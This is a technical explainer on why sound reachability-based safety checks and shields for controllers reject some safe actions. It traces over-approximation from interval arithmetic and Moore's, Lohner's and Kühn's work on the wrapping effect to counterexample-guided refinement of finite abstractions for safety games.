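# Over-approximation in reachability analysis and abstraction: why sound safety checks reject safe actions

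## Why a sound safety check can refuse a safe action

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system can reach from a given starting point. Engineers use it to find out in advance whether a car, a drone or an insulin pump could end up in a dangerous state, and some controllers run this check on every action before taking it. For most systems of interest, nobody can compute the exact set of reachable states, so the check uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. This is called over-approximation. The check rejects dangerous actions, but it also rejects some safe ones, because the larger set includes states the system can never reach and the computation can't distinguish them from the reachable ones.

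### States and reachable sets

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. Its *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, write the rule as a differential equation:

$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), w(t)), \qquad w(t) \in W$$

Here $x$ is the state and $w$ is the *disturbance*, which covers whatever the controller does not choose, such as wind, sensor error and the behaviour of other drivers. The model specifies the set $W$ of values that $w$ may take at any moment, but not their probabilities. When a check examines one proposed action, that action is a fixed part of $f$.

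Write $\xi(t; x_0, w)$ for the state at time $t$ after a start at $x_0$ and a disturbance history $w$. The *reachable set* at time $t$, from a set $X_0$ of allowed starting states, is

$$\mathrm{Reach}_t(X_0) = \{\, \xi(t; x_0, w) : x_0 \in X_0,\ w(s) \in W \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\}$$

and the reachable set over a time interval is the union of these sets over all the moments in it. An *over-approximation*, or outer approximation, is a computed set that certainly contains the reachable set. An *inner approximation* certainly lies within it.

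A check is *sound* if it never accepts an unsafe action under the stated model. A check that uses an outer approximation is sound because the computed set contains the true set, so if the computed set has no unsafe states, the true set has none either. When the computed set does include an unsafe state, that state may be inside or outside the true set, and a sound check has to refuse the action in both cases. *Excess conservatism* is the refusal of actions that are safe under the stated model, caused only by approximation in the check.

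In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan show computed sets of blood glucose levels for two versions of an automatic insulin controller. For one version, the set stays below 260 mg/dl over 24 hours, which proves that the controller keeps glucose below that limit. For the other version, the analysis could not establish the bound. That controller could be dangerous or safe, since an outer set does not provide a concrete trajectory that breaks the limit.

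### Why the exact set is out of reach

Reachability is *undecidable* for many kinds of system, which means that no algorithm can answer the question in a finite number of steps for every system of that kind. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, is enough to make reachability undecidable for these machines. Such machines are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as a thermostat does.

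Switching alone can make reachability undecidable. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that Asarin, Maler and Pnueli found this in systems with three variables that move at a constant velocity within each region of space and change velocity only at the borders. Nonlinear dynamics can also make reachability undecidable, even without switching. Althoff and colleagues note that the problem can be undecidable even for a linear system that moves in discrete steps, if its inputs have to come from a finite union of affine subspaces (points, lines, planes and so on).

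A finite time horizon makes some of these problems decidable, but solving them can still take too much computation. One well-known approach computes the reachable set by solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion.

### What a shield does

A *shield* is a component that either restricts a controller to actions the shield has classified as safe or replaces the controller's other actions. The idea began in hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a traffic-light controller, for a highway and a farm road, that is too complicated to verify in full. A small circuit checks the controller's output. If both lights would be green, the circuit changes the output to an allowed one, and otherwise it passes the output through. The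 paper requires a shield to satisfy correctness, meaning that the combined system always obeys the safety rules, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield departs from the controller's output only when it must.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied this to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and would otherwise have to make dangerous errors to learn to avoid them. Their shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterward.

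The shield has to look ahead. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so forbidding only the last metre would not save it. The standard method is to solve a *safety game*, in which the controller picks actions, the environment picks outcomes, and the controller wins by staying safe forever. To make this computable, the designer replaces the real system with a *finite abstraction*, a model with finitely many states, called cells, that each stand for many real states.

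In words, the solution is to keep the cells that are safe and have an action all of whose successors are kept. As a formula, let $F$ be the set of safe cells, $A$ the set of actions, and $\Delta(s,a)$ the (non-empty) set of cells in which the system may be one step after it takes action $a$ in cell $s$. Start with $K_0 = F$ and repeat

$$K_{k+1} = \{\, s \in K_k : \text{there is an } a \in A \text{ with } \Delta(s,a) \subseteq K_k \,\}$$

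Each round either removes cells or changes nothing, so the process stops because there are finitely many cells. The set $K$ that remains is the *winning region*. The shield allows an action $a$ in cell $s$ exactly when $\Delta(s,a) \subseteq K$.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) do the same computation by growing the set of dangerous cells instead, which takes time linear in the size of the game graph. Their example is a drone flying among buildings in a southwest wind. In one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind may push it into the wall either way, so the cell is dangerous even though the drone has not yet hit anything. The next rounds add the cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, then in three.

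Könighofer and colleagues also list not hindering safe actions as a property of shields. This is true for the finite model, but whether it is true for the real system depends on how the model was built. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof of minimum interference shows this limit. For every action the shield blocks, they construct an environment, not necessarily the actual one, that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action may lead to a violation.

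Their water tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve has to hold each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, and the finite model has a single label for every level above 99 litres. A tank at 93.5 litres would rise to 99.5 at worst, which is no overflow, but the model gives that level the same label as an overflow, so the shield keeps the valve shut. This is excess conservatism, though the amount lost is tiny.

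### Two cars and a 15-metre rule

Suppose a lead car is at $20 + 10t$ metres along a road and a following car is at $10t$ metres, with $t$ running from 0 to 1 second. The gap between them stays at 20 metres because both drive at 10 metres per second. A safety rule requires a gap of at least 15 metres, so carrying on is safe.

Now suppose a check bounds each car's position separately. It places the lead car between 20 and 30 metres and the following car between 0 and 10. The smallest gap these bounds permit is 20 − 10 = 10 metres, which is less than the required 15, so the check rejects the action. But the gap could be 10 metres only if the lead car were still where it was at the start of the second when the following car had reached its position at the end.

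This is the *dependency problem*, in which the computation treats several occurrences of one uncertain quantity, here $t$, as independent. Interval evaluation gives the exact range, apart from rounding, if a function is continuous and each variable occurs at most once in its formula. Ramon Moore proved this theorem in 1966, and *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) restates it. Simplifying $20 + 10t - 10t$ to 20 before putting in any numbers would therefore help, but realistic formulas rarely simplify this well.

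The surplus can be large even for a simple formula. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, evaluate $x(10 - x)$ for $x$ between 3 and 5. The true range is 21 to 25, but interval arithmetic gives 15 to 35, which is five times as wide. If $x$ lies between 3.9 and 4.1 instead, both ranges shrink, but the computed one is still five times as wide. Such factors tend to multiply over a chain of computations. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example of a small neural network whose output is always zero, yet interval rules allow its slope to be anywhere from −1 to 1.

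There are two obvious ways to fix the check for the cars. One is to divide the one-second interval into $n$ equal pieces and check each piece, which bounds the gap by $20 \pm 10/n$ metres. With two pieces the bounds are 15 to 25 metres, and the action just passes. A 19-metre rule would need ten pieces, and more pieces take more computing time. The other way is to keep track of the fact that both positions depend on the same time $t$. If we write $t = 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1, the lead car is at $25 + 5\varepsilon$ and the following car is at $5 + 5\varepsilon$. Subtracting one position from the other cancels the $\varepsilon$ terms and leaves a gap of exactly 20 metres. This method is called affine arithmetic (Stolfi and de Figueiredo).

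### Three sources of surplus

Surplus can enter when a program stores a set as a simple shape such as a box, because the true set seldom has that shape. For the two cars, the true set of position pairs is a line segment from (20, 0) to (30, 10). The box around it is a full square, and its corner (20, 10) is the impossible state that broke the rule. If a program encloses the set in a simple shape again at every step, the surplus can keep growing, which is called the wrapping effect.

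*Finite cells* add further over-approximation because an abstraction records only which cell the system is in. A car that moves forward 10 centimetres per step on a road divided into one-metre cells may stay in its cell or cross into the next, depending on where in the cell it is. The abstraction does not record that position, so it allows the car to cross three borders in three steps. Each crossing is possible from some position in the cell, but a real car cannot make all three because it moves only 30 centimetres. A step that gives rise to such behaviour is called a *spurious transition*, and a shield has to guard against it as if it were real.

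*Bounds on nonlinear terms* are another source of over-approximation. Sets are easy to propagate through linear rules, so many methods replace nonlinear dynamics with a linear rule plus an interval that contains the error. For example, the linear approximation of $x^2$ at 0 is 0, and for $x$ between $-r$ and $r$ the error lies between 0 and $r^2$. Halving $r$ cuts the error bound to a quarter, so the over-approximation is mild for small sets and severe for large ones. The dependency problem also reappears in the error term, because $x$ determines the true error but later steps let it vary independently of $x$. Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out this loss of information in their own method.

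### Caution that belongs to the model

If the two-car model instead lets the lead car drive at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, that car could stand still at 20 metres while the following car reaches 10. A 10-metre gap is then possible under the model. The check computes the same gap as before and refuses the action again, this time correctly. Computing the sets more precisely would not change this result. The check could accept the action only with a smaller set of disturbances, and justifying that set would require evidence that the lead car cannot stop instantly.

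The distinction matters because the two cases look alike from outside. Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019), in *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling*, observe that treating uncertain inputs as worst-case enlarges the reachable set and makes a verdict of "safe" less likely. This happens even when the computation is exact. Designers cannot shrink the disturbance set at will, because the model has to cover everything the real system does. For this purpose, Althoff and colleagues describe conformance checking, which tests whether the model captures all recorded behaviour.

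An experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this sort of caution in isolation. A drone must deliver a package past buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5 per cent chance of displacing it. With a shield that allows no risk over 20 steps, the drone learns a longer route and earns a lower reward. Shields that allow a 3 or 5 per cent risk let it fly between the buildings. All these runs use the same finite model, so the detour comes from the risk limit, not from approximation.

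### Which way each approximation must err

A shield relies on estimates of two sets of states, those the system may reach next and those from which it can stay safe afterwards. To be sound, the shield must overestimate the first set, so that it doesn't leave out a dangerous state the system could reach, and underestimate the second, so that it doesn't let the system enter a state from which the system cannot stay safe.

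*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) defines the ideal version of the second set as the largest *controlled-invariant* subset of the permitted states, meaning that from every state in the subset, some choice of control keeps the system in it forever. If there are disturbances, the control must work under all of them. Without disturbances, the set is also called the *viability kernel*. The set excludes collision-free states from which a collision can no longer be avoided, such as when a robot is moving too fast and is too close to a wall to brake in time.

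In a finite abstraction the first error produces the second automatically. Suppose that a coarse computation gives successor sets $\Delta'(s,a)$ that contain the true ones $\Delta(s,a)$. Both computations start from the same safe cells $F$. If the coarse one has kept no cell that the exact one has dropped, and it finds an action with $\Delta'(s,a) \subseteq K'_k$, then

$$\Delta(s,a) \subseteq \Delta'(s,a) \subseteq K'_k \subseteq K_k$$

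so the exact computation keeps $s$ as well. By induction the coarse winning region lies inside the exact one. The same argument explains why small surpluses can do wide damage. One spurious successor can remove a cell, and that removal can take away the last good action of a neighbouring cell, which then goes too.

With continuous sets, it is harder to convert one task into the other. Mitchell and colleagues explain that computing the states that lead to danger and taking the complement fails in practice, because the set shapes that scale to many dimensions are usually convex and the complement of a convex set is not. They therefore construct an inner approximation of the safe set directly. In one of their test systems, the state rotates about the centre of a square and must stay inside it. The states that can do so forever form the largest disc that fits in the square. If the inner approximation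 has to be a box, it must fit within that disc. The largest such box is a square covering 2/π of the disc, or about 64 per cent, so a check based on it would reject more than a third of the safe starting states.

Some published methods can err on the unsafe side. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point out in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that the usual grid solvers for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation become exact only as the grid spacing approaches zero, and generally do not account for the error at finite spacing. Numerical methods for viability kernels have a similar gap and may label unsafe states as safe. Tabbara and colleagues instead compute an outer bound on the successors of each whole cell, so at every grid resolution their set of safe states may leave out some safe states but does not include unsafe ones.

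## Interval methods and the wrapping effect, 1966 to the 1990s

Mathematicians ran into the problem of growing boxes before anyone used reachable sets to check controllers. Ramon Moore conceived interval analysis in 1958 while working for the aerospace company Lockheed, according to the obituary *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016). An interval calculation replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds outward, so the result is certain to contain the exact answer. Moore's first general program applied this method to differential equations, and he published the book *Interval Analysis* in 1966.

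At each step, the program starts with a box of possible states and expands the solution as a Taylor series in time. It cuts the series off after a fixed number of terms and adds an interval that bounds the remainder. This gives the box for the next step. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, reported that over short times the bounds were often only a few units wide in the last digit. But they took much longer to compute. For a light body moving near two heavy ones, each step took about 5 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second for the same series without bounds.

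Over longer times, the bounds widened much faster than the solutions spread apart. Moore traced this to the boxes, because the set of possible states turns and changes shape as it moves, but at each step the program has to enclose it in a new box with sides parallel to the axes. Even if the true set is a rectangle that rotates without changing size or shape, the computed set can become arbitrarily wide.

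### How fast a rotating box grows

Take a box with half-widths $a$ and $b$, and let $(x, y)$ be a point in it, measured from the centre. A rotation by the angle $\theta$ moves the point to a new horizontal position $x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta$. The largest value this can take is $a|\cos\theta| + b|\sin\theta|$, which is therefore the half-width of the new box. The same argument gives $a|\sin\theta| + b|\cos\theta|$ for the other side. If the box is a square, each rotation followed by a new enclosure multiplies its width by

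$$|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$$

Each 45-degree rotation widens the computed box by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Eight rotations return every state to where it began, but the box is then $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$ times as wide.

Numerical errors usually shrink when a program takes smaller steps. Here the opposite happens. With $n$ equal steps per turn, for $n$ of at least 4, the total growth is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi}{n} + \sin\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^n \;\longrightarrow\; e^{2\pi} \approx 535 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

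| Steps per turn | Angle per step | Growth after one turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 72 |
| 36 | 10° | 199 |
| 360 | 1° | 480 |

This is because the factor is about $1 + \theta - \theta^2/2$ for a small angle $\theta$ in radians. Halving the step roughly halves the surplus each step adds but doubles the number of steps, and the $\theta^2$ term then offsets less of the total growth. Quarter turns add nothing because they map a square onto itself.

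*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) repeats Moore's example with a square 0.1 wide, centred one unit to the right of the origin. After eight 45-degree rotations, the computed square is 1.6 wide and extends from 0.2 to 1.8 horizontally. If a safety rule forbade positions beyond 1.5, the check would reject the full turn, even though no real state gets further than 1.06 from the origin.

Splitting the starting box into smaller ones helps, and Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, note that users of interval methods often have to do it. But each piece grows by the same factor as the whole box. In the small-step limit, the box must be split into about 535 pieces per side, or about 287,000 pieces in two dimensions, for each piece to be no wider after one full turn than the original box. A second turn multiplies the number again. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2024),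 in *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis*, warn that splitting often produces far too many pieces.

A different fixed shape would not remove the problem either. Discs enclose a rotating set without any growth. But consider a step that doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, followed by a step that does the reverse. Together they leave every state where it was, while a program that draws a new disc after each step doubles the radius each time. Boxes handle this system perfectly. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, gives the general rule for a linear step $T$ repeated $n$ times. If the enclosing shape is a ball in some norm (a box is a ball in the maximum norm), the computed radius can exceed the true one by the factor

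$$\frac{\lVert T\rVert^n}{\lVert T^n\rVert}$$

The numerator assumes the worst possible stretching at every single step, and the denominator is the worst stretching over the whole sequence.

### Moving coordinate frames

Moore's remedy was to let the axes move with the solution. The program stores a centre $c$, a matrix $B$ whose columns are the directions of the axes, and a box $r$ of coefficients. Together they describe a parallelepiped, $\{c + Bz : z \in r\}$. If one step of the system multiplies the differences between states by a matrix $A$, the program replaces $B$ with $AB$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. A rotation then turns the axes without adding any surplus.

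The first program that used this technique made the bounds grow faster. It substituted intervals into the formulas too early, so terms that should have cancelled did not, which is the same dependency problem as with the two cars. Moore cancelled the terms by hand and tried again on an oscillator whose state circles the origin at one radian per unit of time. Between times 3 and 9, the error bound grew by a factor of about 15, compared with 420 without the moving frame. As the step size shrinks, the growth factor for plain boxes over the same period approaches $e^6$, or about 403, so wrapping explains nearly all of the growth without the frame.

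Rotation is an easy case because it keeps the edges of the frame at right angles. Most systems stretch some directions more than others, and every edge gradually leans towards the direction of greatest stretch. The frame flattens, and $B$ becomes *ill-conditioned*, which means that writing even a short vector as a combination of its columns can require very large coefficients.

This matters because each step also adds a small error, from rounding and from truncating the series, and the program has to express that error in the frame's coordinates. Suppose the edges have become (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). Moving 1 millimetre straight up then takes 100 units along the second edge and 100 units back along the first. The program stores a separate range for each coefficient and does not record that the two movements cancel, so an error of 1 millimetre up or down widens the parallelogram by 200 millimetres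 on either side.

Researchers have kept looking for better frames. In 2016 Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher analysed "blunting", Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino's method of choosing a matrix that pushes nearly parallel edges apart.

### Lohner's QR method

Rudolf Lohner introduced a more robust frame in his 1988 dissertation at Karlsruhe. After each step, the method computes the edges of the moved parallelepiped and sorts them from longest to shortest. It keeps the direction of the longest edge, then the part of the next edge perpendicular to it, and so on until it has a full set of perpendicular directions. This procedure is QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as an orthogonal matrix $Q$ times a triangular matrix $R$. The method then encloses the moved set and the new error in the smallest box aligned with these directions.

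Perpendicular edges can't collapse into a sliver. Rewriting a cube of new error in the turned frame enlarges it by at most a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, compared with 200 in the example above.

Lohner also separated the uncertainty that comes from the starting set, which may be large, from the errors that the numerical method adds at each step, which are usually tiny, as *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations and the computer-assisted proof* (2016) explains. The program can carry the first part as a matrix times the original box and use the QR frame only for the second, so most of the uncertainty is not enclosed in a new box at each step.

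*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2023) shows that the work per step grows as $d^3$ in dimension $d$ for Lohner's method, which computes a new factorisation at every step, but only as $d^2$ for a single fixed frame once it has been set up. Lohner's method gives a better guarantee when the same linear step repeats. After $n$ steps, the bound for a fixed frame contains the condition number of the system's eigenvectors (a measure of how close to parallel they are) raised to the power $n$. In the bound for Lohner's method, which Revol takes from Nedialkov and Jackson, only the system's own rate of growth or decay is raised to that power.

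The QR frame discards the angle between the edges. Kühn found a simple system in which this loss greatly inflates the computed set. The system applies six steps in a cycle: a horizontal shear, its reverse, a horizontal stretch by a factor of two, a vertical shear, its reverse, and finally the reverse of the stretch. Every state returns to its starting point after six steps. But when a shear tilts the square, the QR method encloses the tilted shape in a rectangle, and the reverse shear then acts on the whole rectangle, including the surplus. The computed set doubles in size with every cycle, and after 1,000 steps it is too large by a factor of about $10^{50}$.

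Thomas Gambill and Robert Skeel had meanwhile tried multiplying the steps together in pairs, then multiplying those products in pairs, and so on, so that each error would pass through fewer operations. Kühn tested this on a slowly shrinking rotation. At 30 degrees per step, the computed bounds did not show the shrinking. Repeated doubling turns 30 degrees into 60, 120, 240 and so on, which never come near the multiples of 90 at which enclosing the rotated set in a box adds no over-approximation.

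### Kühn's zonotopes

Kühn avoided choosing a frame by using zonotopes, which let him keep many more edges. A *zonotope* is a centrally symmetric polytope given by a centre and a list of vectors, called generators, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. A parallelogram has two generators, and a hexagon can have three. The factors work like the $\varepsilon$ in the affine arithmetic of the two-car example.

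Zonotopes suit this problem because a linear step maps a zonotope exactly onto another zonotope. The program multiplies each generator by the step's matrix. To add a box of new error, it appends the edges of that box to the list of generators. Neither operation causes wrapping, but in $d$ dimensions the list gets $d$ vectors longer at every step, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. Eventually the program has to shorten the list by replacing some generators with a box that encloses them, and this brings the wrapping back.

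Kühn boxed small generators often and large ones rarely, because the surplus from boxing is proportional to the size of the generators being boxed. The program sorts the generators into $m$ groups of increasing size, and new errors enter the smallest group. When that group would outgrow the next one, the program boxes the two together and passes the result to the next larger group.

Always boxing the smallest group fails. With two groups that the program treats alike, it boxes each one every second step on average, and the growth is exponential again. Under Kühn's rule, the larger group goes unboxed for long periods. If the system's state does not change and each step adds an error of size 1, a program with two groups boxes everything at steps 1, 3, 7 and 15, so the gaps keep doubling.

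Kühn proved a bound on the surplus that this shortening causes. It assumes that each new error is at most $\delta$ and that no sequence of steps stretches a vector by more than a fixed amount. After $n$ steps the surplus is then at most

$$\delta\, c_1 \exp\!\left(c_2\, n^{1/m}\right)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on $n$. With three groups and 1,000 steps, $n^{1/m}$ is 10. The cost of a step is proportional to $m$, and Kühn found values between 3 and 15 typical. On the six-step cycle that defeated the QR method, ten groups gave a set that grew only by the error added at each step, with no visible surplus.

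The theorem only compares the shortened zonotope with the full one, so it does not cover errors from nonlinear dynamics. Kühn also did not know whether it still holds when the computer rounds its numbers. Even so, the paper gave users a way to reduce wrapping by keeping more generators, which takes more computation. Zonotopes later became a standard tool for linear systems.

### Contracting and expanding systems

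Lohner (2001), in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect*, found the effect not only in differential equations but wherever a calculation feeds its own enclosures back into itself. According to Revol, the cases in the survey include difference equations, repeated multiplication by matrices, triangular systems of linear equations and automatic differentiation. Triangular systems are included because a program solves them row by row, using each answer to find the next, so enclosures pass from row to row as they pass from step to step in solving a differential equation.

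Even a system that pulls all its states together can produce exploding boxes. Revol's example is a digital filter:

$$x_n = 1.8\,x_{n-1} - 0.9\,x_{n-2} + \text{input}$$

In a simulated run, its output peaks at about 22.5 and then settles near 14. The interval version starts with a width of 0.1, which grows to 572 after 12 steps and about $10^{33}$ after 100. A safety check with an upper limit of 100 would fail within the first 12 steps.

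The minus sign causes this, because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. The widths therefore follow the recurrence with +0.9 in place of −0.9. The true states evolve under $A$, while the widths evolve under $|A|$, the matrix of absolute values of the entries of $A$. The long-run growth factor per step is the *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value of a matrix's eigenvalues. It is 0.95 for $A$ and 2.21 for $|A|$.

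If the spectral radius of $|A|$ is also below 1, the computed widths settle and the wrapping is easy to overlook. Suppose a system rotates at $\omega$ radians per second while distances shrink at the rate $\alpha$. With small steps, the true width changes as $e^{-\alpha t}$ and the computed width as $e^{(\omega-\alpha)t}$. The box still shrinks if $\alpha$ is larger than $\omega$, but more slowly than the true set.

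Over-approximation that goes unnoticed can still make a safety check too conservative when disturbances keep arriving. Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees, halves all distances and adds a disturbance of up to 1 in each direction. The computed box settles at a half-width of 3.41, while the exact reachable set has a half-width of only 2.28. The check therefore permanently keeps a safety margin about 50% larger than necessary, and its output gives no sign of the excess.

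One method in Revol's comparison deliberately uses contraction. It multiplies out $k$ steps exactly before computing a new box, with $k$ large enough that the spectral radius of $|A^k|$ falls below 1, so the widths converge. This works for a fixed linear system, where the program can compute $A^k$ in advance.

An expanding system magnifies any surplus in an early interval along with the true spread. Moore's paper shows this growth without any wrapping, using the single-variable recurrence $I_n = 1 - nI_{n-1}$. If $I_0$ is known to within 0.01, then $I_7$ is known only to within 50.4, because the seven steps multiply every difference by 5,040. No better enclosure could reduce that true spread, but the steps would also multiply any surplus in the first interval by the same factor. Running the recurrence backward divides differences by 5,040, so the starting error has almost no effect.

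Kühn's test on the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion, ran into the same limit. Beyond a certain number of generators, adding more gave no improvement, and the enclosure had to keep growing because the solution is unstable. In nonlinear systems, surplus from one step can also increase the error at the next. In Kühn's enclosure of the Hénon map, a simple quadratic system, the error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the set's radius, as it did for $x^2$. Extra generators do not reduce that error directly, which is why later methods such as Taylor models keep some of the nonlinear terms in the description of the set.

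## Refining finite abstractions of games from counterexamples, 2000 to 2025

Smaller cells reduce the surplus in a finite abstraction, but halving the width of every cell in a system with $n$ variables multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$. Most of the new cells may not affect the result. Since 2000, researchers have developed methods that find the cells that are too coarse and split only those.

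### Abstract, check, replay, split

The approach comes from model checking, in which a program searches a finite model of a circuit or software for behaviour that breaks a rule. Engineers typically designed the abstractions by hand, which took considerable creativity and insight, according to *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003). Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this work in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000).

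Their method first derives a coarse model from the program's control structures and checks it against the rule. If the model satisfies the rule, so does the real system. Otherwise, the checker returns a *counterexample*, a sequence of cells that ends in a violation, and the method replays it on the real system. If the replay succeeds, the system has a real fault. If it fails, the counterexample is *spurious*, so the method splits a cell to eliminate it and checks again.

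The car in the earlier example moves 10 centimetres per step along a road divided into one-metre cells. Suppose it starts somewhere in the first cell and must not reach the 3-metre mark within three steps. The abstraction allows it to cross a border at every step and so reach the fourth cell, which begins at that mark. To replay this sequence of cells, the program works out which real positions fit the sequence so far. After one step, a car in the second cell must be between 1 and 1.1 metres. None of these positions leads into the third cell at the next step, so the replay fails there.

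The only positions in the second cell that lead into the third are between 1.9 and 2 metres. The second cell is too coarse because it combines positions the car can have reached with positions from which it could enter the third cell. A split at 1.5 metres separates them. The car now needs one step to enter the lower half of the second cell, another to enter the upper half and a third to enter the third cell, so even in the abstraction it stays short of the 3-metre mark. Ten-centimetre cells along the whole road would also have proved this, but they would have required ten times as many cells as at the start, instead of one more.

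The conference version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), reports an experiment on a large Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches. A latch stores one bit, so 500 latches can hold $2^{500}$ combinations of values, far too many to list.

### Why games need a tree of counterexamples

A shield needs more than this, because it must determine whether the controller has some way to stay safe. For example, a robot on a narrow path could be in one of two states. In state 1 it is near the left edge, and only action $a$, steering right, is safe. In state 2 it is near the right edge, and only action $b$, steering left, is safe. The safe action takes the robot to the other state, and the unsafe one makes it fall off.

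If the abstraction merges the two states into one cell $M$, both actions have the same possible outcomes:

$$\Delta(M,a) = \Delta(M,b) = \{M, \text{fall}\}$$

Either action may lead to a fall, so the safety-game computation removes $M$, and the winning region is empty. A shield built on this model would refuse both actions in both states. Splitting the cell in two gives $\Delta(1,a) = \{2\}$ and $\Delta(2,b) = \{1\}$. Both states are now in the winning region, and the shield allows $a$ in state 1 and $b$ in state 2.

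Replaying single paths would not have revealed the problem. The path from $M$ through $a$ to a fall is real in state 2, and the path through $b$ is real in state 1. But the environment needs both paths from the same state to defeat the controller, and no real state has both. To show that the controller loses, a counterexample must include a winning reply by the environment to every action the controller might take, so it is a tree that branches at each of the controller's choices. With five actions, a tree four steps deep can have 625 paths.

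Thomas Henzinger, Ranjit Jhala and Rupak Majumdar extended counterexample-guided refinement to such games in 2003. A program can replay a tree backward from the violations, finding the real states in each cell where every action fails. In the robot's case, $a$ fails only in state 2 and $b$ only in state 1. There is no state in which both fail, so the tree is spurious. The states where each action fails also show where to split the cell.

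The refusal would be correct if the robot's sensors could not tell the left edge from the right. The controller would then have to choose one action for both states, and either choice could make the robot fall. Splitting the cell helps only because the controller can observe which state it is in.

### Bounding the winning region from both sides

In 2007, Luca de Alfaro and Pritam Roy proposed *three-valued abstraction*, which sorts cells into those from which the controller certainly wins, those from which it certainly loses, and those too coarse to decide. Only the undecided cells need splitting, and the method does not have to pick out individual trees. In 2014, Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues combined this idea with counterexample-guided control in *AbsSynthe*, a program that designs controllers for digital circuits.

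In these circuits, the environment sets some inputs and the controller responds by setting the others. The controller must keep an error signal off forever. Let $T(s,u,a)$ be the set of cells the circuit may enter from cell $s$ when the environment plays $u$ and the controller plays $a$. The real circuit has exactly one next state for each state and pair of inputs, so if the set contains several cells, that is only because $s$ is coarse. The program computes two sets of losing cells. Both start with cells that violate the rule, and both grow until nothing changes:

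$$\text{add } s \text{ to } L^{+} \text{ if there is a } u \text{ such that } T(s,u,a) \cap L^{+} \neq \emptyset \text{ for every } a$$

$$\text{add } s \text{ to } L^{-} \text{ if there is a } u \text{ such that } T(s,u,a) \subseteq L^{-} \text{ for every } a$$

For $L^+$, the environment also chooses which of the possible next cells the circuit enters, while for $L^-$ all of those cells have to be losing. The true losing states therefore include everything in $L^-$ and nothing outside $L^+$. In the robot example, the cell $M$ is undecided. It is in $L^+$ because each action may lead to a fall, but not in $L^-$ because neither action has to.

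AbsSynthe initially represents the circuit's state by only three facts: whether it is the initial state, whether it is known to be losing, and whether the environment might pass through it on the way to a win. If the initial state is in $L^-$, no controller exists. If it is outside $L^+$, the controller wins. Otherwise AbsSynthe discards environment moves that no winning strategy could contain, along with the states that only those moves could reach, and computes $L^+$ again.

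If that does not settle who wins, the program takes one exact step backward in the real circuit from the states already found to be losing. If it finds no new losing states, the controller wins. Otherwise, it adds the new states to the losing ones and makes one more latch visible in the model, giving priority to latches whose next value depends on visible ones. The process must end because eventually every latch would be visible.

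Brenguier and colleagues tested several versions on 534 benchmark problems. They could decide whether a controller exists in under 500 seconds for all but fewer than 30 of them. In the vast majority of cases, the fastest version used no abstraction and solved the safety game on the full circuit, with a compact data structure for large sets of states. Abstraction did better on a family of problems in which the environment can increase a counter and the controller must reset it at the right moment. These circuits have very many reachable states but a simple winning strategy. Brenguier and colleagues suspect that abstraction did poorly elsewhere partly because a low-level circuit description hides the structure that a good abstraction would use.

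### Coarse cells away from obstacles

Cars and robots have continuous states, so engineers usually lay a grid with one cell width over the state space. In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018), Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues instead use several grids, or *layers*, and double the cell width from each layer to the next. They aim to use large cells in open space and small ones only near obstacles.

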